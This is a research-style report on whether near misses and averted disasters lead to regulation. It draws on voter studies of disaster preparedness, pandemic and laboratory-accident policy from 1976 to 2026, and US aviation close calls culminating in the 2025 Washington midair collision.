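### Votes for relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for spending on disasters. They used results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties, along with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief spending helps people after a disaster, for instance by compensating farmers for lost crops, while preparedness spending pays for earlier work such as flood control and emergency training.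 They controlled for permanent differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

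Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. An extra $6.7 million of spending prevented $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 for every dollar spent. Preparedness projects also keep preventing damage in later cycles. Including those benefits, after allowing for interest at 4% a year and wear at 6% a year, raised the estimate to about $15 for every dollar.

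That figure is quite uncertain. Given the margin of error on the 0.105% alone, the return within one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expect additional projects to prevent somewhat less damage because governments probably started with the most urgent ones.

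They then tested why voters ignored preparedness. Projects that started and finished within one term did no better with voters than longer ones, so confusion over which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the reason. Larger projects did no better either. The clearest clue was that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it in that form. A safety rule is like flood control in that it gives no money directly to individuals.

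Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had not heard about the preparedness work. Some of their other evidence suggests that visibility matters a great deal. In January 2005, California's water department warned of catastrophic floods in the Central Valley, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds, whose supporters had mentioned Katrina in their ballot argument. The bonds won majorities even in areas that would gain little from most of the work.

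In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and residents. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in the participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

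Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to how those officials responded. This is a more flattering picture of voters, who apparently judge officials' conduct when they can see it, but they see much less of it when officials avert a disaster.

### Gailmard and Patty's model of underinvestment

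Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that fully rational voters could produce the same pattern. In their mathematical model, prevention costs money now and brings benefits later, and politicians know their own motives while voters don't. The result is an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, and it has three odd features:

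- Incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, and voters are certain of this.
- Voters re-elect these incumbents at very high rates anyway.
- Voters would punish an incumbent who spent more.

The third feature sounds irrational, but it follows from the voters' suspicion that a politician may have bad reasons for spending the money. Suppose that a governor proposes an expensive levee. Voters can't tell whether the levee is necessary or whether the governor wants to give a contract to a friend. They believe that 80% of politicians are honest. They also believe that an honest governor would propose such a levee 10% of the time and a corrupt one 60% of the time. Out of 100 governors, 8 honest ones and 12 corrupt ones would then propose it. A governor who does so has only a 40% chance of being honest, while an unknown challenger has an 80% chance. Voters should choose the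 challenger, even if they would like more levees. (These figures are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

Honest governors can predict this, so they propose fewer levees, which makes the remaining proposals look even more suspicious. Voters understand that they are getting too little protection, but they have no reason to blame a particular incumbent, because an honest replacement would do the same.

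An averted incident could help break this pattern if it gave voters independent evidence that the danger was real. In the levee example, a published engineering report on last winter's near flood would make honest proposals much more common, so voters would have less reason to be suspicious of one. But the report would have to come from someone voters trust more than the governor. If an AI company reports its own near miss and then asks for regulation, voters may similarly suspect that it wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford.

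In *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), by contrast, the incumbent may be competent, meaning better informed than the average voter about the threat, or incompetent. Voters always remove an incumbent if disaster strikes, which gives the incumbent a selfish reason to prevent it. Voters get better policy when they judge politicians on the past than when they look ahead. Together, the two models show that prevention makes a politician look bad if voters mainly fear corruption, but may not if they mainly fear incompetence.

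### Surveys in which voters prefer prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. They say earlier researchers inferred the opposite from election results without asking people what they wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023.

When respondents had to choose a priority in 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with low trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned either concept, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% relief. The 2023 survey gave similar results, so the preference was not just a reaction to the height of the Covid-19 pandemic.

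The researchers also asked people about a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, or had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

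People often tell surveys that they support worthy causes, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general election ballots in a similar period. With only 11 measures, this difference means little. Some of the measures also followed disasters, including California's flood bonds after Katrina. The ballot evidence therefore shows that voters will pay for prevention when asked directly, but not that they will do so without a disaster to remind them.

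Both research teams could be right, because they measured different things. In Healy and Malhotra's elections, most voters had probably never heard about the flood control work in their county. In the survey experiment, every respondent learned exactly what the governor had done and what it cost. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If politicians expect no reward for prevention, they may not publicise it, and so voters won't reward them for it.

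The surveys also cast some doubt on the suspicion in Gailmard and Patty's model, because respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention. However, the survey described the governor's spending as prevention and gave respondents no reason to doubt that description, whereas a real governor's opponents would.

### Presentations that should increase support for rules

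None of these studies measured support for a new law after a near miss, so the practical lessons are inferences. The best-supported lesson is to present the incident as a disaster that almost happened and say precisely what prevented it. For example, "a part of the vessel flew past the tank" shows that luck was involved, while "the tank was undamaged" can describe the same explosion but suggests that the plant is safe. If the safeguards worked as designed, a description that emphasizes luck would be misleading, and opponents of a rule would be right to object.

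A count of incidents should help supporters of a rule most when people didn't know that such incidents happened. In the probability example, the alarm came entirely from learning that dangerous events were more common than expected. Once people know how common they are, each further harmless event is mildly reassuring. An industry can then argue that a long list of near misses without a disaster shows how well its safeguards work. Supporters would need to answer with details of how close each near miss came to disaster.

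The airline study suggests comparing the incident with an accident people remember, as the Chemical Safety Board's chairman did when he mentioned Bhopal. There may be no good comparison for a new technology, and a far-fetched one could damage the credibility of those who use it.

Naming the official or agency that could have acted should also help, because it would make it harder for an incident to become an argument between parties. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) cites an experiment by Malhotra and Kuo in which people judged officials in a more principled and less partisan way when they had clear information about each official's duties.

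Finally, supporters can propose a specific rule and admit what it costs. Respondents in the study by Gilens and colleagues backed prevention even when they knew it meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. They were most persuaded by the argument that disasters cause enormous losses and the government must do what it can to prevent them, and next by the argument that prevention is more efficient than relief. A near miss can support both arguments if somebody estimates the damage it would have done.

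## Pandemic threats and laboratory accidents, 1976 to 2026

Officials who prepare for a disaster that never comes are sometimes punished, not just ignored by voters. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a flu pandemic that did not happen, and the head of the agency responsible lost his job.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, infected an estimated 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. In March an advisory committee told the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. One committee member wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait.

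The CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended making enough swine flu vaccine for the whole population. The CDC argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the programme at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and Congress provided $137 million. This account comes from *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), in which Sencer and Millar were defending their own work.

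Before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines, but an official returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." That summer the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits.

On August 2, reports came from Pennsylvania that older men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia had died of a flu-like illness. Laboratory tests ruled out influenza by August 4, but Congress still rushed through a liability law in about a week, after months of warnings about swine flu had failed to produce one. Without the deaths, the law might have stalled, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 review by the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg.

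Vaccination began in October. The CDC was watching closely for side effects and found an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Early figures suggested it was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Since nobody had found the swine flu virus spreading outside Fort Dix, even a small risk was hard to justify, and officials suspended the campaign on December 16. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had pressed for immediate vaccination, recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that critics called the effort "a fiasco and disaster".

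The memory of 1976 may also have hurt later vaccination programmes. The CDC planned to buy 8 to 9 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine a year for people at high risk, but bought 3.4 million and then 2.4 million before the programme ended in 1980. Iskander, Strikas and colleagues (2013), in *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, blame tight budgets, so it isn't clear how much 1976 contributed. They also credit the swine flu scare and the return of another flu strain in 1977 with prompting the first US pandemic plan in 1978.

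Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer's main mistake was to combine two decisions. The government had to decide quickly whether to manufacture the vaccine, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject it. They suggest that the government could have started vaccinating once a second outbreak reached a set size.

Sencer and Millar reply that a pandemic could have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination, and that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. State officials who doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of another outbreak. That seems optimistic, because the actual campaign reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, although more people would presumably have come forward if the disease had been spreading. A trigger would have involved some risk, but the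 government would have avoided giving tens of millions of people a vaccine with rare side effects for no benefit.

### DeLeo's account of policymaking before harm

The 1976 virus stopped spreading by itself, so no one averted a pandemic. But the government had to decide what to do before there was much harm, as it does with any threat it prevents. The political scientist Rob DeLeo calls this "anticipatory policymaking". He began developing the idea in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (DeLeo, 2010), a case study of bird flu.

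In DeLeo's account, a rising indicator takes the place of a sudden event. Health agencies count cases and deaths, and experts use the counts to predict how a disease will develop. Somebody must then persuade policymakers that the numbers are signs of a coming crisis, while opponents offer a less alarming interpretation. Even if policymakers act, they may never learn whether they made the right choices. DeLeo told Murphy in *Getting Ready for Disaster* that nobody could test the plans for a bird flu pandemic because no such pandemic had occurred.

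DeLeo and colleagues later classified disease threats by how fast the cases mount and how long the threat lasts:

| | Cases mount slowly | Cases mount quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Threat lasts weeks or a few months** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: US policymakers paid little attention | SARS, 2003: attention rose sharply, then faded |
| **Threat lasts many months or years** | H5N1 bird flu: policymakers had time to prepare | Covid-19: several policy windows opened, mostly used for relief |

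Slow, persistent threats give governments the best chance to prepare. DeLeo and colleagues expect governments to use that chance to improve their response to the hazard, for example by buying medicines, rather than to remove its causes.

### Bird flu and the 2006 preparedness law

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when 6 of 18 patients died and the authorities killed more than 1.5 million chickens. It reappeared in people in 2003 and spread through Asia. About 60% of known patients died, but nearly all had caught the virus from poultry. Experts feared it would begin to pass easily between people.

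On November 1, 2005, President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza. *Avian Influenza Facts and Fiction* (2005) reports that he asked Congress for $7.1 billion, including $5 billion for vaccine production and stockpiles of vaccines and medicines. Eight days later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on whether the country was prepared. The government followed with a plan of more than 300 activities in May 2006, when the avian influenza virus had not yet caused a pandemic.

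The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act became law in December 2006. It called for a review of every state's pandemic plan, and it created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps companies develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies. States eventually received $550 million to prepare for a flu pandemic, and the federal government published scores for their plans in January 2009. Congress also revisited the rules on vaccine liability, which had delayed the 1976 campaign.

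An indicator therefore helped the response to a threat progress as far as a law, without a disaster in the United States. But the law mainly funded and organised preparation, so, like the Y2K laws, it is weaker evidence that an averted incident can lead to rules that an industry opposes.

Real disasters also helped prompt planning for bird flu. Iskander and colleagues list the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 among the events that advanced planning. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans two months before Bush's announcement, and politicians probably did not want to look unprepared again. H5N1 itself also killed people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress to ask President for update on National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza* cites a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 258 people infected and 154 killed worldwide.

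### Disease counts, Congress and the press

DeLeo and colleagues tested whether attention follows case numbers, using data for 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They counted entries in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor of Congress, and *New York Times* stories that mentioned Covid-19, SARS, bird flu, swine flu or Ebola. They compared these totals with WHO counts of human cases worldwide.

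The study used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot. It measured cases in standard deviations, or typical distances from the average, to put the diseases on a common scale. In this model, an increase of one standard deviation in cases multiplies the expected number of entries or stories by *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. For bird flu in Congress, the coefficient is 0.318, and *e*^0.318 is about 1.37, an increase of 37%.

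The paper treats the coefficients as percentage changes, which is roughly right when they are small but badly understates the effect of Covid-19 on press coverage. It reports an increase of more than 300%, but the coefficient of 3.394 means about 30 times as many stories. The table uses the converted figures.

| Disease | One standard deviation, in cases per quarter | *Congressional Record* entries | *New York Times* stories |
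| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 | About 1.7 million | +103% | About 30 times as many |
| SARS | About 685 | +17% (weak evidence) | +37% |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | About 1,526 | No clear effect | +48% |
| H5N1 bird flu | About 8 | +37% | No clear effect |

Eight more bird flu cases worldwide were associated with a larger increase in congressional attention than 685 more SARS cases. Members of Congress were probably reacting to what the bird flu virus might become. Swine flu, which infected far more people, had no clear effect on either measure, and neither did the smaller Ebola outbreaks.

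However, these are correlations. Human cases of bird flu were rising in the years when Bush asked for billions of dollars, and some of the entries in the *Congressional Record* would have been about that request. The regression also measures only how often people mentioned the diseases, so it covers at most the first two stages of response.

### The 2009 pandemic and South Korea's MERS outbreak

A flu pandemic did arrive in 2009, but it came from a swine flu virus that originated in Mexico, and it was much milder than people had feared. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* compares the WHO's figure of 18,500 deaths worldwide with about 1 million in the 1968–69 pandemic and 50 million in 1918–20.

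Critics accused the WHO of overreacting. Two senior Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed its "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans", according to the Australian magazine Inside Story. They argued that the WHO's definition of a pandemic had required a completely new virus and widespread severe disease, and that the WHO dropped both requirements shortly before a virus appeared that met only the looser definition. They did not accept the theory that drug companies were behind the alarm.

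The complaint about the definition is reasonable, because governments had tied expensive plans to the word "pandemic", which no longer implied severity. But the count of 18,500 deaths made the pandemic look milder than it was, because it included only deaths confirmed by a laboratory. A CDC-led team later estimated that the virus had killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people. That estimate appeared after most of the public argument was over, as did the official reports on Y2K.

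The US Congress debated the Obama administration's response at length, but DeLeo and colleagues note that it mostly passed funding for vaccines. Iskander and colleagues, most of whom worked at the CDC, conclude that the response showed the value of the earlier planning.

South Korea reacted very differently to a much smaller outbreak. In May 2015 a traveller brought back Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe disease caused by a coronavirus. It spread mainly through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the hospitals, so people could not avoid them or tell whether they had been exposed.

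That summer the National Assembly changed the law to require that, during a serious outbreak, the government disclose where infected people had been, including the hospitals that treated them. The government also raised the rank of its disease control agency and created a fast procedure for approving tests in an emergency. In February 2020 it used that procedure to approve a Covid-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case.

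The 2009 pandemic killed far more people in the United States alone than MERS did in South Korea, yet the smaller outbreak led to more specific reforms. One reason may be that people judge an outbreak by what they expected. The 2009 pandemic was milder than officials had warned, while few South Koreans had expected MERS to reach their hospitals. The Korean government had also made an obvious mistake that a law could correct. Because MERS killed 38 people there, it was a small disaster rather than an averted one, and it can't show that reform would have followed without those deaths.

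### The laboratory accidents of 2014

Three accidents at US government laboratories in 2014 are a better test, because none of them killed anybody.

In June the CDC discovered that one of its Atlanta laboratories had sent out anthrax bacteria that its staff wrongly believed were dead. The receiving laboratories lacked the right protection, and about 80 workers may have been exposed. In July the CDC's leaders learned that its flu laboratory had supplied the Agriculture Department with a supposedly mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The recipients had noticed that their chickens were dying, and staff in the flu laboratory had known about the contamination since May. Also in July, a scientist clearing out a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, found vials of smallpox virus forgotten since the 1950s.

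The CDC temporarily closed both laboratories and stopped sending out samples of dangerous pathogens. A House subcommittee held a hearing within a week. On October 17 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, citing the recent laboratory accidents as one reason. In this research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve.

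The pause came only about four months after the first accident, and nobody had died. But the accidents involved a failure to kill bacteria, a contaminated sample and a badly kept storage room. None came from a gain-of-function experiment, so a ban on making viruses more dangerous would not have prevented them.

The policy stream helps explain the mismatch. Scientists had argued about gain-of-function research since 2011, when two teams made H5N1 spread between ferrets, and the government had adopted a policy on dangerous research in 2012. In July 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists used the accidents to argue that mistakes happen even in the best laboratories, so nobody should create new pandemic viruses there. They acted as policy entrepreneurs who already had a remedy. Their argument was sound, if limited, since a laboratory that can lose track of smallpox could also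 lose track of an enhanced flu virus.

The White House could also act without Congress, because it was only withholding federal funding. Regulators usually face more resistance when they restrict a private industry, as they did with California's refineries. The West African Ebola epidemic may also have contributed to the pause, since doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States less than three weeks earlier.

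### From the funding pause to the 2026 ban

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with expert review of individual projects. The government broadened oversight in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the riskiest research and write stricter rules. The deadlines for those rules passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported.

The government finally issued the policy on July 20, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Its main procedures are as follows:

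1. Before applying for money, researchers must state in writing whether their project could produce one of the banned results.
2. If it could, they and their institution must assess the risks and plan how to avoid those results.
3. A new independent board reviews the project and advises the funding agency. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared no such risk.
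4. If research already under way may fall under the ban, the researchers must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research or most purely computational work, such as using software to design a pathogen. Banning privately funded research would require a new law. Agencies had until mid-November to publish detailed guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH paused in 2025 must stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

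The 2014 accidents only partly explain this ban. Concern about laboratory leaks grew after Covid-19, which some people believe came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. Whichever view is right, the suspicion of a leak had a political effect. The 2014 accidents led to a pause and then to case-by-case review, and an outright ban came only after a pandemic that killed millions of people.

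In August 2026, NIH published a separate draft biosafety policy that deals more directly with what went wrong in 2014 (NIH, 2026). It would extend NIH's existing rules, which cover genetically modified material, to all biological hazards. NIH accepted comments until October 19.

### Why some threats led to reform and others to complaints

Much seems to depend on whether the visible harm came from the danger or the response. After the 1976 campaign, the visible victims were people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, and nobody could identify anyone the vaccine had saved from swine flu. The response to H5N1 was largely plans and stockpiles, which cost money but injured hardly anyone. They were also useful for other emergencies, so their supporters did not need a bird flu pandemic to justify them.

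An incident is also more likely to lead to regulation if it exposes a specific failure. South Korea had concealed the names of hospitals, and American laboratories had mishandled deadly pathogens, so both governments could promise to correct something. In 2009 the main complaint was that the WHO had followed its plans too closely, which gave politicians little reason to strengthen them.

These are only a few well-known cases, and they are hard to classify. The 1976 campaign ended Sencer's career at the CDC but also led to a national pandemic plan. The gain-of-function rules, which began with a set of harmless accidents, now draw complaints. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Lipsitch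 warns that the 2026 policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects still suspended in September concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

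## Aviation close calls before and after the 2025 Washington collision

By 2017, US aviation had been collecting confidential reports of near misses for four decades, but collecting them doesn't oblige anyone to act. Close calls have since reached the public in different ways. After an Air Canada jet nearly landed on occupied aircraft in San Francisco in 2017, federal investigators held a full public inquiry. A run of runway incidents in early 2023 drew heavy press coverage just as Congress had to renew the powers of the aviation regulator, the FAA. Near Washington's Reagan airport, computers logged thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners, but hardly anyone looked at the totals until a collision killed 67 people in January 2025.

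### San Francisco, July 2017

Just before midnight on July 7, 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 from Toronto was approaching San Francisco, where the left of two parallel runways was closed and dark. The pilots mistook the lit right-hand runway for the left one, so they aimed to the right of it, at a taxiway where four airliners full of passengers were waiting to take off. A United Airlines pilot on the taxiway warned the control tower, a Philippine Airlines crew switched on their landing lights, and the Air Canada pilots pulled up. Accident investigators at the NTSB calculated that the Air Canada plane cleared the first waiting jet by 10 to 20 feet, according to Fox Business' *NTSB faults Air Canada pilots for last year's near disaster* (2018).

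The NTSB released images of the approach. KQED's *NTSB* reported that the jet had descended to 59 feet above the ground, much closer to the other aircraft than people had thought. John DeLisi, the NTSB's head of aviation safety, said the board had never before considered a major investigation of an event without injuries or damage.

The NTSB had no direct evidence of how the crew had made their decisions. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody told the board about the incident for nearly two days. By then the recorder had overwritten the audio from the approach.

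The NTSB made six recommendations to the FAA and one to Canada's transport ministry. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*, the NTSB wanted cockpit equipment that warns pilots when they are not lined up with a runway, a better way to signal that a runway is closed, and airport radar that can detect an aircraft about to land on a taxiway.

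The NTSB can't make the FAA adopt its recommendations, and the immediate changes were small. By September 2018 the FAA had ended visual approaches, in which pilots steer by what they can see, at San Francisco at night when the adjacent runway is closed, according to AVweb. It had also set new rules for late-night staffing in the control tower. *NTSB report details five close-calls involving aircraft at San Francisco International Airport* (Rodriguez and Elias, 2018) describes five incidents there in 16 months, so a local rule was reasonable, but it didn't cover other airports with parallel runways.

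In October 2018 the NTSB also recommended that cockpit recorders keep 25 hours of sound, and that airlines refit existing aircraft by 2024. Insurance Journal's *Time to Upgrade Airline Black Boxes, Says Safety Board* (2018) reports that the board cited several dozen investigations in which recordings had been overwritten. In 2016, before the San Francisco incident, the United Nations' aviation agency had adopted a 25-hour standard for large commercial aircraft built from 2021, and Europe had a similar rule. The FAA still took five years after the NTSB's recommendation to propose its own 25-hour rule.

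### The runway incidents of 2023 and the recorder law

On January 13, 2023, an American Airlines jet taxied across a runway at New York's Kennedy airport while a Delta jet was accelerating down it for takeoff. Three weeks later in Austin, Texas, a controller cleared a Southwest airliner to take off from a runway while a FedEx cargo plane was descending through fog to land on it. The FedEx crew pulled up with less than 200 feet between the aircraft. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

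Journalists covered these and several similar incidents as a pattern. In March the FAA held a safety summit with airlines, unions and investigators. It then began work on a rule requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and planned a committee on wider use of aircraft data, according to FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*. In August *The New York Times* used internal FAA records to report at least 46 close calls involving airlines in July. In November an FAA-appointed review team led by the agency's former head, Michael Huerta, warned that controller shortages, old equipment and unreliable funding were eroding safety.

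The FAA published its proposal on December 4, 2023, but Congress passed a broader requirement before the agency had finished. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the final rule, sets out the difference:

| | FAA's 2023 proposal | The law of May 16, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newly built airliners | One year after the final rule, which would have meant February 2027 | From May 2025 |
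| Airliners already in service | No requirement | By May 2030 |

Cost was one reason for the FAA's caution. A 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft, but the agency estimated that refitting the existing fleet would cost about $582 million. The NTSB and L3Harris, an equipment manufacturer, replied that the FAA had counted far too many aircraft.

Pilots' unions objected that employers or prosecutors might misuse the longer recordings. The FAA replied that its rules already bar it from using recordings to impose penalties, a protection like the one for confidential incident reports. It conceded that it doesn't control what airlines do with the recordings they own.

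Congress renews the FAA's legal authority every few years. The 2018 renewal became law on October 5, days before the NTSB published its recorder recommendation. The next was due at the end of September 2023, and Congress completed it in May 2024 after several short extensions. The recommendation therefore came just too late for one of the scheduled policy windows that Kingdon described, and the next was about five years away.

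The close calls and the deadline probably helped at different stages. The 2023 incidents prompted the FAA to start writing a rule that the NTSB had wanted since 2018. That was an agenda window, in the terms of the revised framework that Signé describes. The renewal supplied the decision window. Congress had to pass some version of the bill, so supporters of refitting older aircraft did not need to get a separate law through both chambers. Without the deadline, new airliners might have received the recorders more than 20 months later, and older ones perhaps not at all. (The FAA might also have finished its own rule on a different date if Congress had not intervened.)

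No US airline had suffered a major fatal crash since 2009, so this is good evidence that averted incidents can contribute to a binding rule without a disaster. The rule is modest, though, because the recorders are cheap, other countries already required them, and they help investigators after an incident but don't stop a pilot from landing on a taxiway. Airlines also don't have to finish refitting their older aircraft until almost 13 years after the San Francisco incident.

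The same law allowed five more daily round trips at Reagan airport, although senators from Virginia and Maryland objected on safety grounds. The increase was small, adding ten take-offs and landings to about 800 commercial ones a day. But Congress was evidently willing to add traffic at a crowded airport in a bill that also responded to close calls.

### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

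The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that crossed the approach to one of the runways. Homendy (2026) testified to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying at the recommended maximum of 200 feet above the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but Army pilots assumed that it had. The Black Hawk was at about 278 feet when the aircraft collided.

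NTSB investigators found warnings in several databases. Pilots wrote only a small share of them, and most of the large numbers come from automatic tracking. The detection totals in the second and third rows are from KBIA (2025), and the other figures are from testimony by Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB.

| Type of record | Period | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
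| Detections within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Detections within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

The two 85s come from different databases and match only by coincidence.

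The 15,214 encounters amount to about one for every 62 commercial take-offs and landings, but many were probably routine. Controllers near the airport often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, so helicopters could pass fairly close to them. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are better evidence of danger.

### Who held the data and why the route stayed open

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had access to nearly all of these sources. One of its systems automatically flags flights that may have been unsafe, and it produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers of the reports mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period.

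The other organisations each had much less information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the tracking data. The Army took no part in the national programme for sharing safety data and didn't routinely use even the information the FAA published. Nobody in the helicopter's brigade had filed a report about a near midair collision.

Helicopter crews often didn't know that they had come too close to an airliner, because many helicopters lack the equipment that sounds a collision warning. One helicopter operator changed its procedures once it was told that it had been setting off warnings in airliners, and this required no publicity or new law.

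The airport's controllers had also warned the Air Traffic Organization directly. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that their superiors gave little explanation for not adopting it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for danger spots on the ground.

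An FAA order required officials to review helicopter routes every year, but the agency could produce no record that anyone had done so for the Washington chart. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the placement of the route, the lack of regular reviews and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations. The NTSB also blames the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to teach pilots about errors in their altimeters.

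"There clearly were indicators," Homendy said in March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. That is easier to say after a crash. The controllers' proposals are stronger evidence than the totals because they singled out this stretch of river years before the collision.

### The route closure and the bills in Congress

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the runway whose approach it crossed. Three days later, the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether. Controllers had proposed this for years, and the FAA did it within about six weeks of the accident, so the obstacle was hardly technical. The agency also reduced arrivals and added controllers, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*.

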